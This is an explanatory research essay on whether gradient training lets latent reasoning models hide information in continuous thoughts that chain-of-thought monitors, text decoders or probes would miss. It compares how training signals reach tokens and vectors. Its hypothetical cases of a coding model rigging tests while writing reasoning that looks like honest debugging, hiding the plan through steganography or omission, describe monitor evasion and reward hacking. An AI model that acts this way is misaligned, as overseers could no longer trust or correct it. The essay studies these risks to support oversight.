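# Why gradient training can hide information in continuous thoughts more easily than in sampled tokens

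## Reasoning in tokens, reasoning in vectors, and what a monitor reads

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Such models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A person or a second program can read these steps and look for signs of misbehaviour. A smaller group of experimental models, called latent reasoning models, does some or all of its intermediate reasoning without writing it out. These models instead pass a vector, which is a long list of numbers, from one step to the next. This vector is called a continuous thought, and nobody can read it directly.

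Some AI safety researchers expect hidden information to be easier to learn in vectors than in text, mostly because of how training works. To hide something in text, a model has to find a code by chance and then be rewarded for using it. Gradient training can adjust each number in a vector directly, including in ways that don't show up when someone translates the vector into words. Evidence that hidden information is easy to learn in vectors is often only weak evidence that training in fact puts it there, and vice versa.

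### From a vector to a word and back

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of network that operates on vectors, or lists of numbers, rather than on words. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments or single characters, and converts each token into a vector called an embedding (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer computes a new vector from what lower layers computed at that position and at earlier ones. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states or activations.

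To choose the next token, the model multiplies the hidden state from its last layer by a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" might get a probability of 0.95, with the other tokens sharing the rest. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, looks up its embedding, places that embedding at the next position, and runs the layers again.

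*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how little information passes through sampling. The model caches its earlier activations, so later positions can use them, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced. A result computed near the top can therefore return to the bottom for further work only as the single sampled token.

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose many signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bases a case for oversight on this limit. In a transformer, any sufficiently long series of dependent reasoning steps must pass through the written text at some point. Korbak and colleagues think people can understand this text by default, because training on human writing leaves a model with a strong tendency to use words as people do. They concede that tokens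 could in principle take on meanings that nobody can decode.

### Coconut: feeding the vector back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Its only change to how a language model runs is to add a latent stretch between an opening and a closing marker. Within that stretch, the model computes no token scores and samples no tokens. Instead, it uses its last hidden state, unchanged, as the input embedding for the next position. After a set number of these steps, the closing marker switches the model back to text.

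Hao and colleagues taught the model to use continuous thoughts in stages. They first trained it in the usual way on problems with written solutions. Then, at stage *k*, they replaced the first *k* written steps with *k* × *c* continuous thoughts, where *c* is the number of vectors allotted to each step. For GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, *c* was 2. At the first stage, the model was given the question, produced two vectors, and then wrote the solution from its second step onward. By the third stage it produced six vectors, and a last stage removed any written reasoning that remained before the answer.

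During training, each token in a written step is scored against the next token of the solution in the training data, but a continuous thought has no such target. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicted, covers only the text that comes after the thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains a thought to be useful for predicting later text, not to compress the sentence it replaced. Any vector that helps with that prediction can therefore serve as the thought.

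The results, on the small model GPT-2, were mixed. On GSM8k, Coconut got 34.1% of answers right, against 16.5% for a model trained to answer at once and 42.9% for one that wrote its steps out. On ProsQA, a logic puzzle that requires a search through a network of relations, Coconut scored 97.0% and the written chain 77.5%. Hao and colleagues also ran the staged training with a meaningless "pause" token in place of each vector, and that version scored 96.6% on ProsQA, so the contents of the vectors may have added almost nothing on that task. On GSM8k the pause version scored only 24.1%, so there the contents do seem to matter. When they dropped the stages and trained with continuous thoughts from the start, GSM8k accuracy fell to 14.4%, no better than the model that answered at once. This suggests that gradients do not readily fill a vector with useful content without the staged training.

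Coconut has also been hard to scale up. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) found that its average score on four maths benchmarks was about level with that of written chains in a model of 3 billion parameters (50.3% against 50.5%), but far lower at 8 billion (41.5% against 61.7%). They attribute this to hidden states from the top layer not resembling the embeddings that the bottom layers learned to accept. Wang and colleagues instead built a model that still samples a token at every step, then blends the previous hidden state with that token's embedding to form the next input. At 1 billion parameters, it matches or approaches ordinary transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. This kind of design produces a readable chain of thought while also passing a second stream of vectors from step to step.

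### Two ways to train

Backpropagation is the standard method for adjusting a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training can change. After each prediction, the training software computes the loss, a measure of the error, and works backward through every arithmetic operation that led to it. For each weight and each intermediate number, it calculates how a small change would have affected the loss. The results are called gradients, and training uses them to nudge all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The method needs an unbroken path of smooth arithmetic, which Coconut provides, since everything between a thought and the final answer is additions, multiplications and smooth functions. In the online discussion of *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, a reply on behalf of the team confirms that they did not block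 gradients anywhere in the chain. Gradients from the error in the answer therefore reach every thought. Wang and colleagues also let gradients through, but over a much shorter stretch, because their training runs the feedback loop for only a few steps.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples complete attempts at a problem (researchers call this exploration), a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. This works even if gradients can't flow from the reward back to the model, but it can strengthen only what the model has already tried. Developers train today's reasoning models largely this way. Korbak and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on outcomes, nothing in this phase directly supervises the chain of thought, which only has to lead to a good answer.

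Sampling a token is not differentiable, so backpropagation stops there. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI control nonprofit Redwood Research, notes that no gradient passes from the input of one step back to the output of the step before. Some estimators can carry a signal past the sampling step, but they add noise. Gradients do still flow between positions through attention, because later positions read the cached activations of earlier ones. An ordinary text-reasoning model therefore already has a gradient-trained channel made of vectors, but it cannot feed the contents of those vectors back into its first layer for further processing.

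### Three readers

A chain-of-thought monitor automatically reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so the developer can block the action, replace it or look more closely. It is cheap to run and needs no access to the model's internals. But a fully trained Coconut model writes out almost none of its reasoning, so the monitor has almost nothing to read.

One can still try to translate a continuous thought with a text decoder, which is any procedure that turns a hidden state into words. The simplest decoder applies the model's own output table and softmax to the thought, as in ordinary token prediction, and lists the most likely tokens. Hao and colleagues did this, although the thoughts were never meant to map back to language. On a maths problem, the first thought often decoded to intermediate values of the calculation, which is encouraging. But a decoder-based monitor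 would judge each thought only by such a list, so it would be only as reliable as the translation, which can look plausible even when it leaves information out.

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on labeled hidden states, for example a few thousand thoughts each from runs that ended in an honest answer and runs that ended in a lie. It outputs a score for one property, not a translation. It can detect information that never appears as a word, so it suits vectors that, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) puts it, "have no inherent textual interpretation". But someone has to think of the property first and collect examples of it.

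Whether information counts as hidden therefore depends on how a monitor looks for it. A probe can easily detect a fact that appears in neither the written text nor the decoded words.

### What counts as hiding

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, so that nobody suspects a message exists. The essay *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* distinguishes it from code words and encryption, which can look suspicious. Steganography is possible in ordinary language because there are many ways to say the same thing. For example, "I'm hungry" and "My stomach is grumbling" mean about the same, so the choice between them can encode hidden information.

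Suppose a coding model is told to make a failing test suite pass, and it plans to rig the tests instead of fixing the bug. With steganography, its chain of thought reads like honest debugging, but the choice of dash or bullet on each line records which tests to rig, and later steps use that record. With omission, the chain also reads like honest debugging but contains no hidden code, because the model makes its decision within its activations and never writes it down. Korbak and colleagues warn of this case, in which the text is benign and the incriminating part is elsewhere, so even the closest reading of the text would not recover it. With shorthand, the model writes a line such as "t3 t7 hardcode, skip fix", which is hard to read but states the plan, so a patient reader will find it.

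Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy written to reduce confusion among researchers, classifies compressed sentences, invented jargon and mixtures of languages as "linguistic drift" and argues against calling them steganography. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also excludes words merely reused in a constructed language from steganography. Yet *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) treats "steganographic reasoning" and "encoded reasoning" as synonyms. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) make the most useful distinctions in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. In steganographic messaging, the model conceals a value it already has. In steganographic reasoning, it computes step by step in the concealed medium,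 reading back what it hid. Encoded reasoning is computation in an illegible format that makes no attempt to look innocent. Obfuscation is a broader term for any change that makes reasoning less informative to a monitor, whether by code, omission or altered activations.

Continuous thoughts fit this scheme awkwardly, because a vector has no text that could serve as cover until a decoder produces it. If a thought decodes to harmless words but also carries information that later steps use, in directions the decoder ignores, then the decoded words act as the cover text. This is the closest a latent reasoning model can come to steganography. It requires no pressure to conceal anything, because the decoder already ignored those directions before training began.

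### How much each channel could carry

Discussions of latent reasoning usually begin by comparing how much information a token and a hidden state can carry. A choice among 100,000 equally likely tokens carries $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, the figure quoted in *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* ("neuralese" is a nickname for long reasoning in vectors). A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for a model with a smaller hidden state, giving about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for the hidden state.

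These figures are upper limits, and both tokens and vectors can carry far less in practice. After "The capital of France is", sampling the next token conveys almost nothing because the token is so predictable. For vectors, *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful estimate, multiplying the number of coordinates that effectively vary by the logarithm of the number of values the receiver can distinguish in each. If only 100 of the 4,096 coordinates vary usefully and the rest of the model can distinguish four levels in each, the thought carries 200 bits, which is the most that about twelve tokens can carry. Even this assumes that every combination of levels can occur, and the paper adds that the usable amount depends on how well one part of the system encodes information and another part reads it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also raises the possibility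 that tokens preserve just the distinctions that matter in the vector space, and that the information lost in sampling is mostly superfluous.

The difference in capacity between vectors and tokens matters less for hiding information than its size suggests. Whether to rig the tests is one bit of information, and a chain of a hundred tokens can carry up to 1,660 bits, so text has enough room for any short secret. A vector capacity of 65,536 bits doesn't help a model that never learns to use it.

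### The argument, step by step

That leaves learning. Redwood Research gives the closest recent statement of the worry. Backpropagation through a representation, it argues, can change the representation in ways that correspond to nothing a person would understand, and much more so than reinforcement learning, which searches mainly among outputs descended from human text. Spelled out in full, the argument needs these steps:

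1. Drawing a token interrupts backpropagation. Training by reward can strengthen a code in text only after the model has produced something like it by chance and a better score has followed. This holds for codes a model must discover. Someone who already has a code can teach it from worked examples, with no search at all.
2. Feeding the hidden state back keeps the path whole. The gradient from the answer reaches every number in every continuous thought, and it adjusts the part of the network that writes a message together with the part that uses it. Coconut's failure without staged training shows that a signal can arrive and still teach little.
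3. Text decoders miss some of what later steps can use. There are changes to a continuous thought that alter the answer and leave the decoded words as they were.
4. If all this is so, then for equal training effort a model learns to carry information past a decoder-based monitor in vectors more easily than past a chain-of-thought monitor in text. This is the claim about ease.
5. Something in real training favours the unread directions. Information placed there might simply improve the answers, or a monitor's verdict might enter the reward and penalise the readable version. One commenter on *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* doubted the first of these for text: a model that has a useful fact early on can just write it down, so why would training reward a code over plain words?
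6. Training therefore does put hidden information into continuous thoughts. This is the claim about occurrence, and it can be false even if the claim about ease is true.

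## Theory: how the training signal reaches a token and a vector

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument contrast a signal that training has to find by sampling with one that backpropagation can calculate directly. A one-bit example shows how large this difference can be, and that it depends more on the training method than on whether the model uses tokens or vectors. Some methods train vectors as slowly as tokens, and others train discrete symbols as quickly as vectors.

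### Score-function and pathwise gradients

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) derives both methods from the same problem. A network with weights $\theta$ samples a value $x$ with probability $p(x;\theta)$, and $x$ then receives a score $f(x)$. Training requires the gradient of the average score, $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)]$.

For the score-function estimator, write the average as a sum over all possible values, $\sum_x p(x;\theta) f(x)$. The weights affect only the probabilities, so only those need differentiating. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the result is again an average over draws of $x$:

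$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\big].$$

The software can therefore draw a value, get its score, and multiply that score by the gradient of the value's log-probability. Averaged over many draws, the resulting updates make high-scoring values more likely. The method needs only the output of $f$, so $f$ can be a program that runs unit tests or a person's thumbs-up. It works for discrete values such as tokens because their probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score leaves the average gradient unchanged and usually makes the individual estimates much less noisy. Reinforcement learning on language models is based on this estimator.

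For the pathwise estimator, write $x$ as a smooth function of the weights and of some separate noise $\varepsilon$, so that $x = g(\varepsilon;\theta)$. A Gaussian draw, for example, is its mean plus scaled noise, $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. The weights now sit inside the function, and the derivative can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(g(\varepsilon;\theta))\big].$$

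This is backpropagation averaged over the noise, or plain backpropagation when there is no noise. It requires a differentiable score and an $x$ that changes smoothly with the weights. A sampled token does not change smoothly. With the noise held fixed, a tiny change in the weights either leaves the token unchanged or switches it to a different one, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

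Where both estimators apply, the pathwise one is usually much less noisy. Mohamed and colleagues explain that a score-function estimate multiplies by the whole score, including parts the weight doesn't influence, while a pathwise gradient includes only the ways the weight affects the score. In their test on a small medical classification problem with 31 input features, the score-function estimator with five samples per step needed a learning rate ten times lower to avoid diverging. But the noise in a pathwise gradient depends on how steeply the score can change, and for some sharply varying functions the pathwise estimator was the noisier of the two.

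A language model usually contains both smooth arithmetic and random draws. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule for computing gradients in such a system. Each random draw contributes a score-function term for the weights that affect its probabilities through smooth steps. Each unbroken smooth route from a weight to the loss contributes a pathwise term. No derivative passes through a draw, so how the training signal reaches a hidden message depends on where the draws are.

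### One bit through two channels

A sender sees a number $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. A receiver sees only the sender's message and has to recover $s$. The sender has one weight, $a$, and the receiver has one, $b$. At the start, the sender's messages carry no information ($a = 0$) and the receiver reacts to messages only slightly ($b = 0.1$).

In the vector channel, the message is the number $a s$, the receiver's guess is $b a s$, and the loss is $(s - bas)^2/2$. Since $s^2 = 1$, the loss equals $(1-ab)^2/2$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-b(1-ab)$. At the start this is $-0.1$ whether $s$ is $1$ or $-1$, so a single example is enough to determine that $a$ should rise, and how fast. The derivative with respect to the receiver's weight $b$, $-a(1-ab)$, is zero until $a$ moves. After that, growth in each weight speeds up growth in the other. With a step size of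 0.1 and one example per step, $ab$ passes 0.9 after about forty steps; perfect recovery is $ab = 1$.

In the token channel, the sender draws one of two tokens, and the drawn token equals $s$ with probability $(1+a)/2$. The receiver copies the token with probability $(1+b)/2$ and otherwise guesses the opposite. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. The guess is therefore correct with probability $(1+ab)/2$, so the average gradient for $a$ is $b/2 = 0.05$.

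The software has to estimate that average from individual samples. At $a = 0$, the derivative of the drawn token's log-probability is $+1$ if the token equals $s$ and $-1$ if it doesn't. With a baseline of ½, the reward counts as $+½$ or $-½$, so each estimate is either $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and only 55% of them are positive. The variance is $0.25 - 0.05^2 = 0.2475$. Reducing the standard error to the size of the mean therefore takes $0.2475/0.0025 = 99$ samples (199 without the baseline), and even then their average has the wrong sign about one time in six. With the baseline, the general formula for the number of samples is $1/b^2 - 1$, so if the receiver reacts ten times more weakly, with $b = 0.01$, it takes about 10,000.

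Both gradients are proportional to $b$, so both vanish at $b = 0$, where the receiver ignores the message and the sender gets no training signal through either channel. Backpropagation can only amplify a sensitivity to the message that the receiver already has, but a large network with random or pretrained weights will nearly always have some.

At the other extreme, when $b = 1$, the formula gives zero. If the receiver always copies the token, every try gives an estimate of exactly $+0.5$, with no noise. So training through tokens is slow only for messages that the receiver hasn't yet learned to use. A pretrained language model already reacts strongly to plain English, so reward can quickly teach it to write a useful fact in plain English. New codes need many more samples, which is the main reason to expect reinforcement learning on text to favour readable reasoning.

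The two-token example understates how hard it can be to learn a code in tokens, because its sender tries each token half the time. A language model might give the code word it needs a probability of $10^{-4}$. That word first appears after 10,000 draws on average, and more than a third of the time it still hasn't appeared by then. Even then, training reinforces the word only if the receiver reacts to it and the attempt scores better than usual. If the code requires two such words in the same attempt, the average wait is 100 million attempts. But a model that already uses the word one time in ten will produce it almost at once, so the difficulty depends on which codes a pretrained model is already inclined to produce.

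Randomness unrelated to the hidden bit widens the gap further. Suppose the bit matters in only one episode out of ten, and a coin toss decides the outcome in the other nine. In the token channel, each estimate is still $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, but the mean falls to 0.005, so the number of samples needed rises from 99 to about 10,000. In the vector channel, the derivative is exactly zero in the nine irrelevant episodes, and nine samples are enough. A reasoning model's reward likewise depends on hundreds or thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular hidden message.

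### Rewarding the answer and differentiating the thoughts

The comparison may be unfair because the vector channel had a smooth loss, while the token channel had only a right-or-wrong reward. Developers would presumably train a capable latent reasoning model with outcome rewards too. Suppose, then, that the vector message is still $as$, but the receiver draws its guess at random, with probability $(1+ab)/2$ of being correct, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess. The objective is now the same as in the token channel, and so is the average gradient of $b/2$. The only difference is that the random draw happens after the message is sent instead of in the message itself.

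A correct guess contributes $+½$ times the derivative of its log-probability, which is $b$ at the start, and a wrong guess contributes $-½$ times $-b$. Either way the estimate is $b/2 = 0.05$, so one sample gives the exact gradient. With thousands of possible answers the estimates would be noisy, but the noise would shrink in proportion to $b$, whereas in the token channel it stays the same size however weak the signal gets.

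The same thing happens when one trains a Coconut-style model on outcomes. Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*, writes out the derivatives. Let $x$ be the question, $h_1$ to $h_T$ the continuous thoughts, $y$ the sampled answer, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ a baseline. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\beta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, h_T(\theta))\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for that answer. Nobody differentiates the reward. The software still estimates the gradient by sampling answers and scoring them. But the log-probability of the answer is a smooth function of the thoughts, and each thought is a smooth function $f$ of the one before it, so the chain rule runs all the way back:

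$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}.$$

Once the model has sampled a better-than-average answer, backpropagation computes how every number in every thought should change to make that answer more likely, so training doesn't require the model to explore different thoughts as well as different answers.

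Other recent systems divide the work in the same way. *LanteRn* (2026), which mixes text with vectors that represent parts of an image, applies the reinforcement-learning objective only to the text tokens and lets gradients flow back through the vectors by ordinary backpropagation. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) also leaves the thoughts out of the objective. Reinforcement learning compares the probability of each output before and after an update, and a hidden state computed without randomness has no usable probability, so the method makes this comparison only at text positions.

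Sampling still limits what this recipe can teach, because the model learns nothing unless some answers score better than others. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attempt to feed raw hidden states back into a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. The model wrote nonsense and every attempt earned zero, so there were no better attempts to reinforce. Jung ran into a related problem with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at one problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. In a Coconut-style model the thoughts are the same every time, so when the model also picks its most likely answer tokens, all the attempts are identical and every reward equals the average. GSM8K accuracy stayed at exactly 27.29%. To vary the attempts, Jung randomly switched off a tenth of certain units, keeping the same ones off for a whole attempt.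 Accuracy rose only to 29.01%, compared with 62.47% when the same base model writes its reasoning out.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) found that GRPO did not improve a model that reasons in continuous thoughts. The share of GSM8K problems solved at least once in four attempts rose from 76.0% to 82.5% for the model that reasons in text, but fell from 29.9% to 24.1% for the latent model. They point out that the latent model writes no intermediate tokens for the reward to strengthen, so its thoughts get only an indirect signal through the answer. An indirect signal looks very efficient in the one-bit example, but evidently that isn't enough in practice. An exact gradient gives the best small change to the current model, but if the model's thoughts are poor to begin with, small changes may not lead to useful ones.

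Özeren and Assenmacher also tried to remove sampling from the training signal. They trained a small linear scorer to predict, from a single continuous thought, whether the model would answer correctly, then trained the model by backpropagation to produce thoughts with higher predicted scores. Training was unstable when they updated the scorer along the way. When they froze it, training became smooth and the predicted scores rose steadily, but accuracy did not. They attribute this partly to the scorer going out of date as the model changed, and partly to the model exploiting it. This bears on step 3 of the argument because it shows that gradient training can change a vector to get the desired output from whatever reads it, without making the vector more useful for its task. This might be harder or easier with a text decoder than with a linear scorer.

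### Adding noise to the thoughts

Backpropagating through a whole chain of thoughts takes a lot of memory, and a popular alternative makes the thoughts themselves random. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, start from "soft tokens". Instead of drawing one token, the model averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and uses this average as its next input. Butt and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the average, about a third as large as a typical embedding. A noisy thought $\tilde h_t$ does have a usable probability, because the distribution around the noiseless value $h_t$ is known:

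$$\log \pi(\tilde h_t) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \tilde h_t - h_t \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Multiplying this by the reward gives a score-function estimate. Training then moves each noiseless thought towards the noisy value it took if the attempt went well, and away from that value if the attempt went badly.

In the one-bit example, this makes the vector channel need many samples, as the token channel does. Let the message be $as + \sigma\varepsilon$, and let the chance of a correct guess depend on the message as before. The average gradient is still $b/2$, but the number of samples needed is now $1/(\sigma^2b^2) - 1$. With noise as large as a full-strength message ($\sigma = 1$), this is 99, the same as for the token channel. With noise a third of that size, it is 899, because smaller nudges change the reward less and their effect is harder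 to detect. Real thoughts have thousands of coordinates, and Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of this estimator often grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled.

So a latent reasoning model trained this way has to find hidden codes by trial, much as a text model does. It still has an advantage, because Gaussian noise nudges the thought in every direction on every attempt, while a text model rarely samples a code word with probability $10^{-4}$.

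The method works better than one might guess from these numbers. Butt and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with hundreds of soft tokens per problem and no worked solutions to imitate. On maths problems, these models matched models trained with ordinary tokens when each had one attempt, and beat them when each had 32. The best results came from training with soft tokens and then running the model with ordinary ones. A code carried only in the vectors probably contributed little to those results, because ordinary sampling would have destroyed it.

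Noise sometimes helps with raw hidden states too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) identifies the lack of randomness in thoughts as the main obstacle to exploring them, and reports that Coconut improved significantly under GRPO once the noise had a suitable size. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) found that applying GRPO directly to latent reasoning is unstable. Its listed causes include noise that moves thoughts into regions the model can't handle, and harm from fitting several correct latent paths at once. The one-bit example has a version of the second problem. The weights $a = b = 1$ solve the task, and so do $a = b = -1$, which is the same code with the signs swapped. Their average is $a = b = 0$, which transmits no information about the bit.

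### Gradients through discrete symbols

Some methods can also pass a gradient through a discrete choice. One of them, Gumbel-softmax, builds on an exact way to sample from the model's probabilities, which is to add a particular kind of random noise (Gumbel noise) to each token's score and take the token with the highest total. Gumbel-softmax replaces "take the highest" with a softmax, which gives a smooth mixture of tokens dominated by the winner, and a gradient can pass through that mixture. The cruder straight-through method uses the real, discrete token on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the token had been its smooth average.

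In the one-bit example with squared-error loss, the straight-through method works almost as well as a vector. The token is $+1$ or $-1$, and its average given $s$ is $as$, so the backward pass treats the token's derivative with respect to $a$ as $s$. At $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$, the gradient estimate is $-0.09$ when the token matches $s$ and $-0.11$ when it doesn't. The mean is $-0.1$, which is the true gradient, and one sample is enough for a good estimate. Later in training the estimate becomes biased, because its mean is $-b(1-ab)$ while the true gradient for this loss stays at $-b$. It still has the correct sign until the code is nearly perfect.

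Step 1 of the argument therefore depends on the training method, because discrete tokens alone do not force a model to find its codes by trial and error. If a developer trained written reasoning with a straight-through gradient from the answer back into the tokens, a code could form in text about as easily as in vectors. Discrete tokens protect text when they are combined with reinforcement learning that treats each token as a sampled action.

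The same idea appears in work on soft tokens. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) argues that Gaussian noise almost always pushes a soft token to a point that no small mixture of real tokens could produce. It adds Gumbel noise to the token scores instead, so every thought the model tries is still a valid mixture of real tokens. This restriction should also make the thoughts easier to decode, though that is not why the paper uses it.

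### The recipes side by side

The table's last column gives the number of samples at which the standard error of the sender's gradient is no larger than the gradient's mean, in the one-bit example with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$.

| Training recipe | What the model draws at random | How the signal reaches the intermediate step | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training through continuous thoughts, as in Coconut | Nothing | Pathwise, from the loss on the text that follows | 1 |
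| Outcome reward, deterministic thoughts | The answer | Score-function at the answer, then pathwise from the answer's log-probability back through the thoughts | 1 |
| Outcome reward, noise added to thoughts | Every thought, and the answer | Score-function at each thought | 99 with noise as large as the message, 899 with noise a third as large |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on tokens | Every token | Score-function at each token | 99 |
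| Straight-through or Gumbel-softmax training of discrete symbols | Every symbol | Approximately pathwise, with some bias | 1 (straight-through) |

These numbers describe a single weight at the very start of learning, so they are a poor guide to how long a real training run would take. They do show that being continuous and being easy to learn by gradient are different properties, and that anyone judging how easily a given latent reasoning model could learn to hide information should look first at how its developers trained it.

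### The path through attention

The row for ordinary token training leaves out the path through attention. When training makes a rewarded token more likely, the gradient of its log-probability also flows back into the cached activations at every earlier position, and no chain-of-thought monitor reads those either. One could therefore object that continuous thoughts add nothing new.

The gradient from an outcome reward can improve deterministic vectors inside a standard transformer. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) inserts a few adjustable vectors into a middle layer of ordinary language models, between the question and the model's written reasoning, and leaves the models' weights unchanged. For each question, it repeatedly samples a piece of reasoning, scores it, and adjusts the vectors using the gradient of every written token's log-probability. Accuracy averaged 64.5% over five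 models and three benchmarks, 6.6 points higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Some of that gain came from simply disturbing the vectors, since random changes also helped, but following the reward gradient did better than random changes in a direct comparison on three of the models.

The objection is therefore right for a short secret. If a model decides early on to rig the tests, backpropagation can strengthen both how it stores that decision in its activations and how it later reads it, without encoding the decision in the text. In the one-bit example, a message sent through attention behaves exactly like a continuous thought.

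Sampled tokens and continuous thoughts differ in how much work the model can do on hidden information. Each layer reads only from lower ones, so information moves up at least one layer whenever attention carries it from one token position to another. A model with 94 layers therefore allows at most 94 such moves before the information has to pass through a sampled token, however many tokens the model writes. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts about 470 sequential operations in Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with about five in each of its 94 layers. One commenter there also argues from attention that unreadable thinking can stretch across an entire reasoning trace but has to remain shallow.

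Continuous thoughts remove that limit on depth. Hao and colleagues run one forward pass per thought and a final one for the text that follows, so the path through a 12-layer model with six thoughts is 84 layers deep. A model like Qwen3-235B with a hundred thoughts would run about 47,000 sequential operations between one readable token and the next, and the gradient could in principle pass through all of them. A token model can learn just as directly to keep a fact out of its text, but it can't learn to do a long calculation on that fact, such as planning how to rig a complicated test suite without getting caught, unless the calculation fits within one pass through its layers or part of it goes through the text.

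### Long chains and truncated backpropagation

In practice, gradients can shrink or grow too much over a long chain of thoughts. At each step back, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the derivative of one thought with respect to the one before it. If that factor is typically 0.9, a signal sent back through 50 thoughts keeps about half a percent of its strength. If it is 1.1, the signal grows 117-fold, and small differences between examples become huge differences between gradients. Pathwise gradients can then be noisier than score-function ones. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that researchers have known since the 1990s that recurrence and depth tend to amplify the variance of gradients, and treats the lack of a fix as evidence that there is no easy one.

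Memory and computing time are the more immediate problems. The software has to keep the activations from every forward pass in memory until the backward pass is finished, and it can't compute the thoughts in parallel, because each one depends on the last. Butt and colleagues say these computational constraints limited Coconut to six thoughts.

The usual way around this is truncated backpropagation, which runs the whole chain forward but sends gradients back through only the last few steps. Geiping and colleagues used it to train a recurrent-depth model, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token. Suppose the model runs 32 rounds and the gradient covers the last eight. If round 3 writes a message that round 32 reads, no gradient reaches round 3 to reinforce writing it. The model might still learn to write the message, because all the rounds share the same weights,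 so whatever the last eight rounds learn about storing and reading information also applies in round 3. But any message that has to travel further than eight rounds lacks the direct, exact signal that makes vectors so easy to train in the one-bit example.

Some reinforcement learning systems seem to cut the gradient path through the continuous thoughts completely. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) trains agents that alternate between text, tool calls and continuous thoughts. It records the thoughts while the agent works, then feeds them back in unchanged during the weight update and recomputes only the probabilities of the sampled text. This makes the update a single parallel pass, which is far more efficient than rebuilding the chain one thought at a time. If the software treats the recorded thoughts as constants, as the description suggests, no gradient runs from a thought back into the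 computation that produced it. Only the path through attention is left, so the training signal reaches the model's hidden reasoning no more deeply than in an ordinary token model.

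## Theory: what a text decoder leaves unread

A gradient that reaches every number in a continuous thought threatens oversight only if some changes to those numbers leave the decoded words unchanged (step 3 of the argument). Which changes the simplest decoder can miss depends on the geometry of the model's output table.

### From 4,096 numbers to 32,000 scores

The hidden state is a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, and the output table is a matrix $W$ with one row $w_t$ for each of the $V$ tokens. The token scores are $z = Wh$. In Llama 2 7B, the smallest model that Cancedda (2024) analysed in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, $d$ is 4,096 and $V$ is 32,000.

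A change $\delta$ to the state leaves every score exactly the same if $W\delta = 0$, meaning $\delta$ is at right angles to every row of $W$. But 32,000 rows will normally span all 4,096 dimensions, so only $\delta = 0$ qualifies. Anyone who had all the scores at full precision could then solve for $h$. The better-known limit is on which outputs are possible. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that $d$ numbers are too few to produce every possible list of $V$ probabilities.

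There are small exceptions. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a direction that raised all scores equally, if the table had one, would have no effect on the decoded text. Models also normalise the state before applying the table, which divides out its overall size. If a latent reasoning model feeds back the state from before normalisation, the decoded text won't reflect the vector's length, although later layers might use it.

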